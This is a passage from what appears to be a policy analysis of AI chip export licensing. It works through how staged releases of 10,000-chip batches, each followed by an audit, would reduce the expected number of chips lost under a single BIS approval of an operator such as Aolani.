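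BIS could also approve an operator once but release the chips in stages. Suppose the 50,000 chips came in five batches of 10,000, with an audit after each of the first four, and that each audit had an even chance of exposing a mistaken approval:

2% × 10,000 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + 1/16) = about 390 chips lost on average

That is well below the 1,000 in the original comparison, with one review and four audits instead of 50 licences. The chance of losing all 50,000 chips falls from 2% to about 0.1%. Staged release suits new operators such as Aolani. It also guards against missed audits, because the next batch cannot ship until the auditors have visited. But if BIS had too few auditors, an honest operator would again be waiting for the agency, so BIS would need to commit to a date for each audit before the operator signed contracts with its customers.
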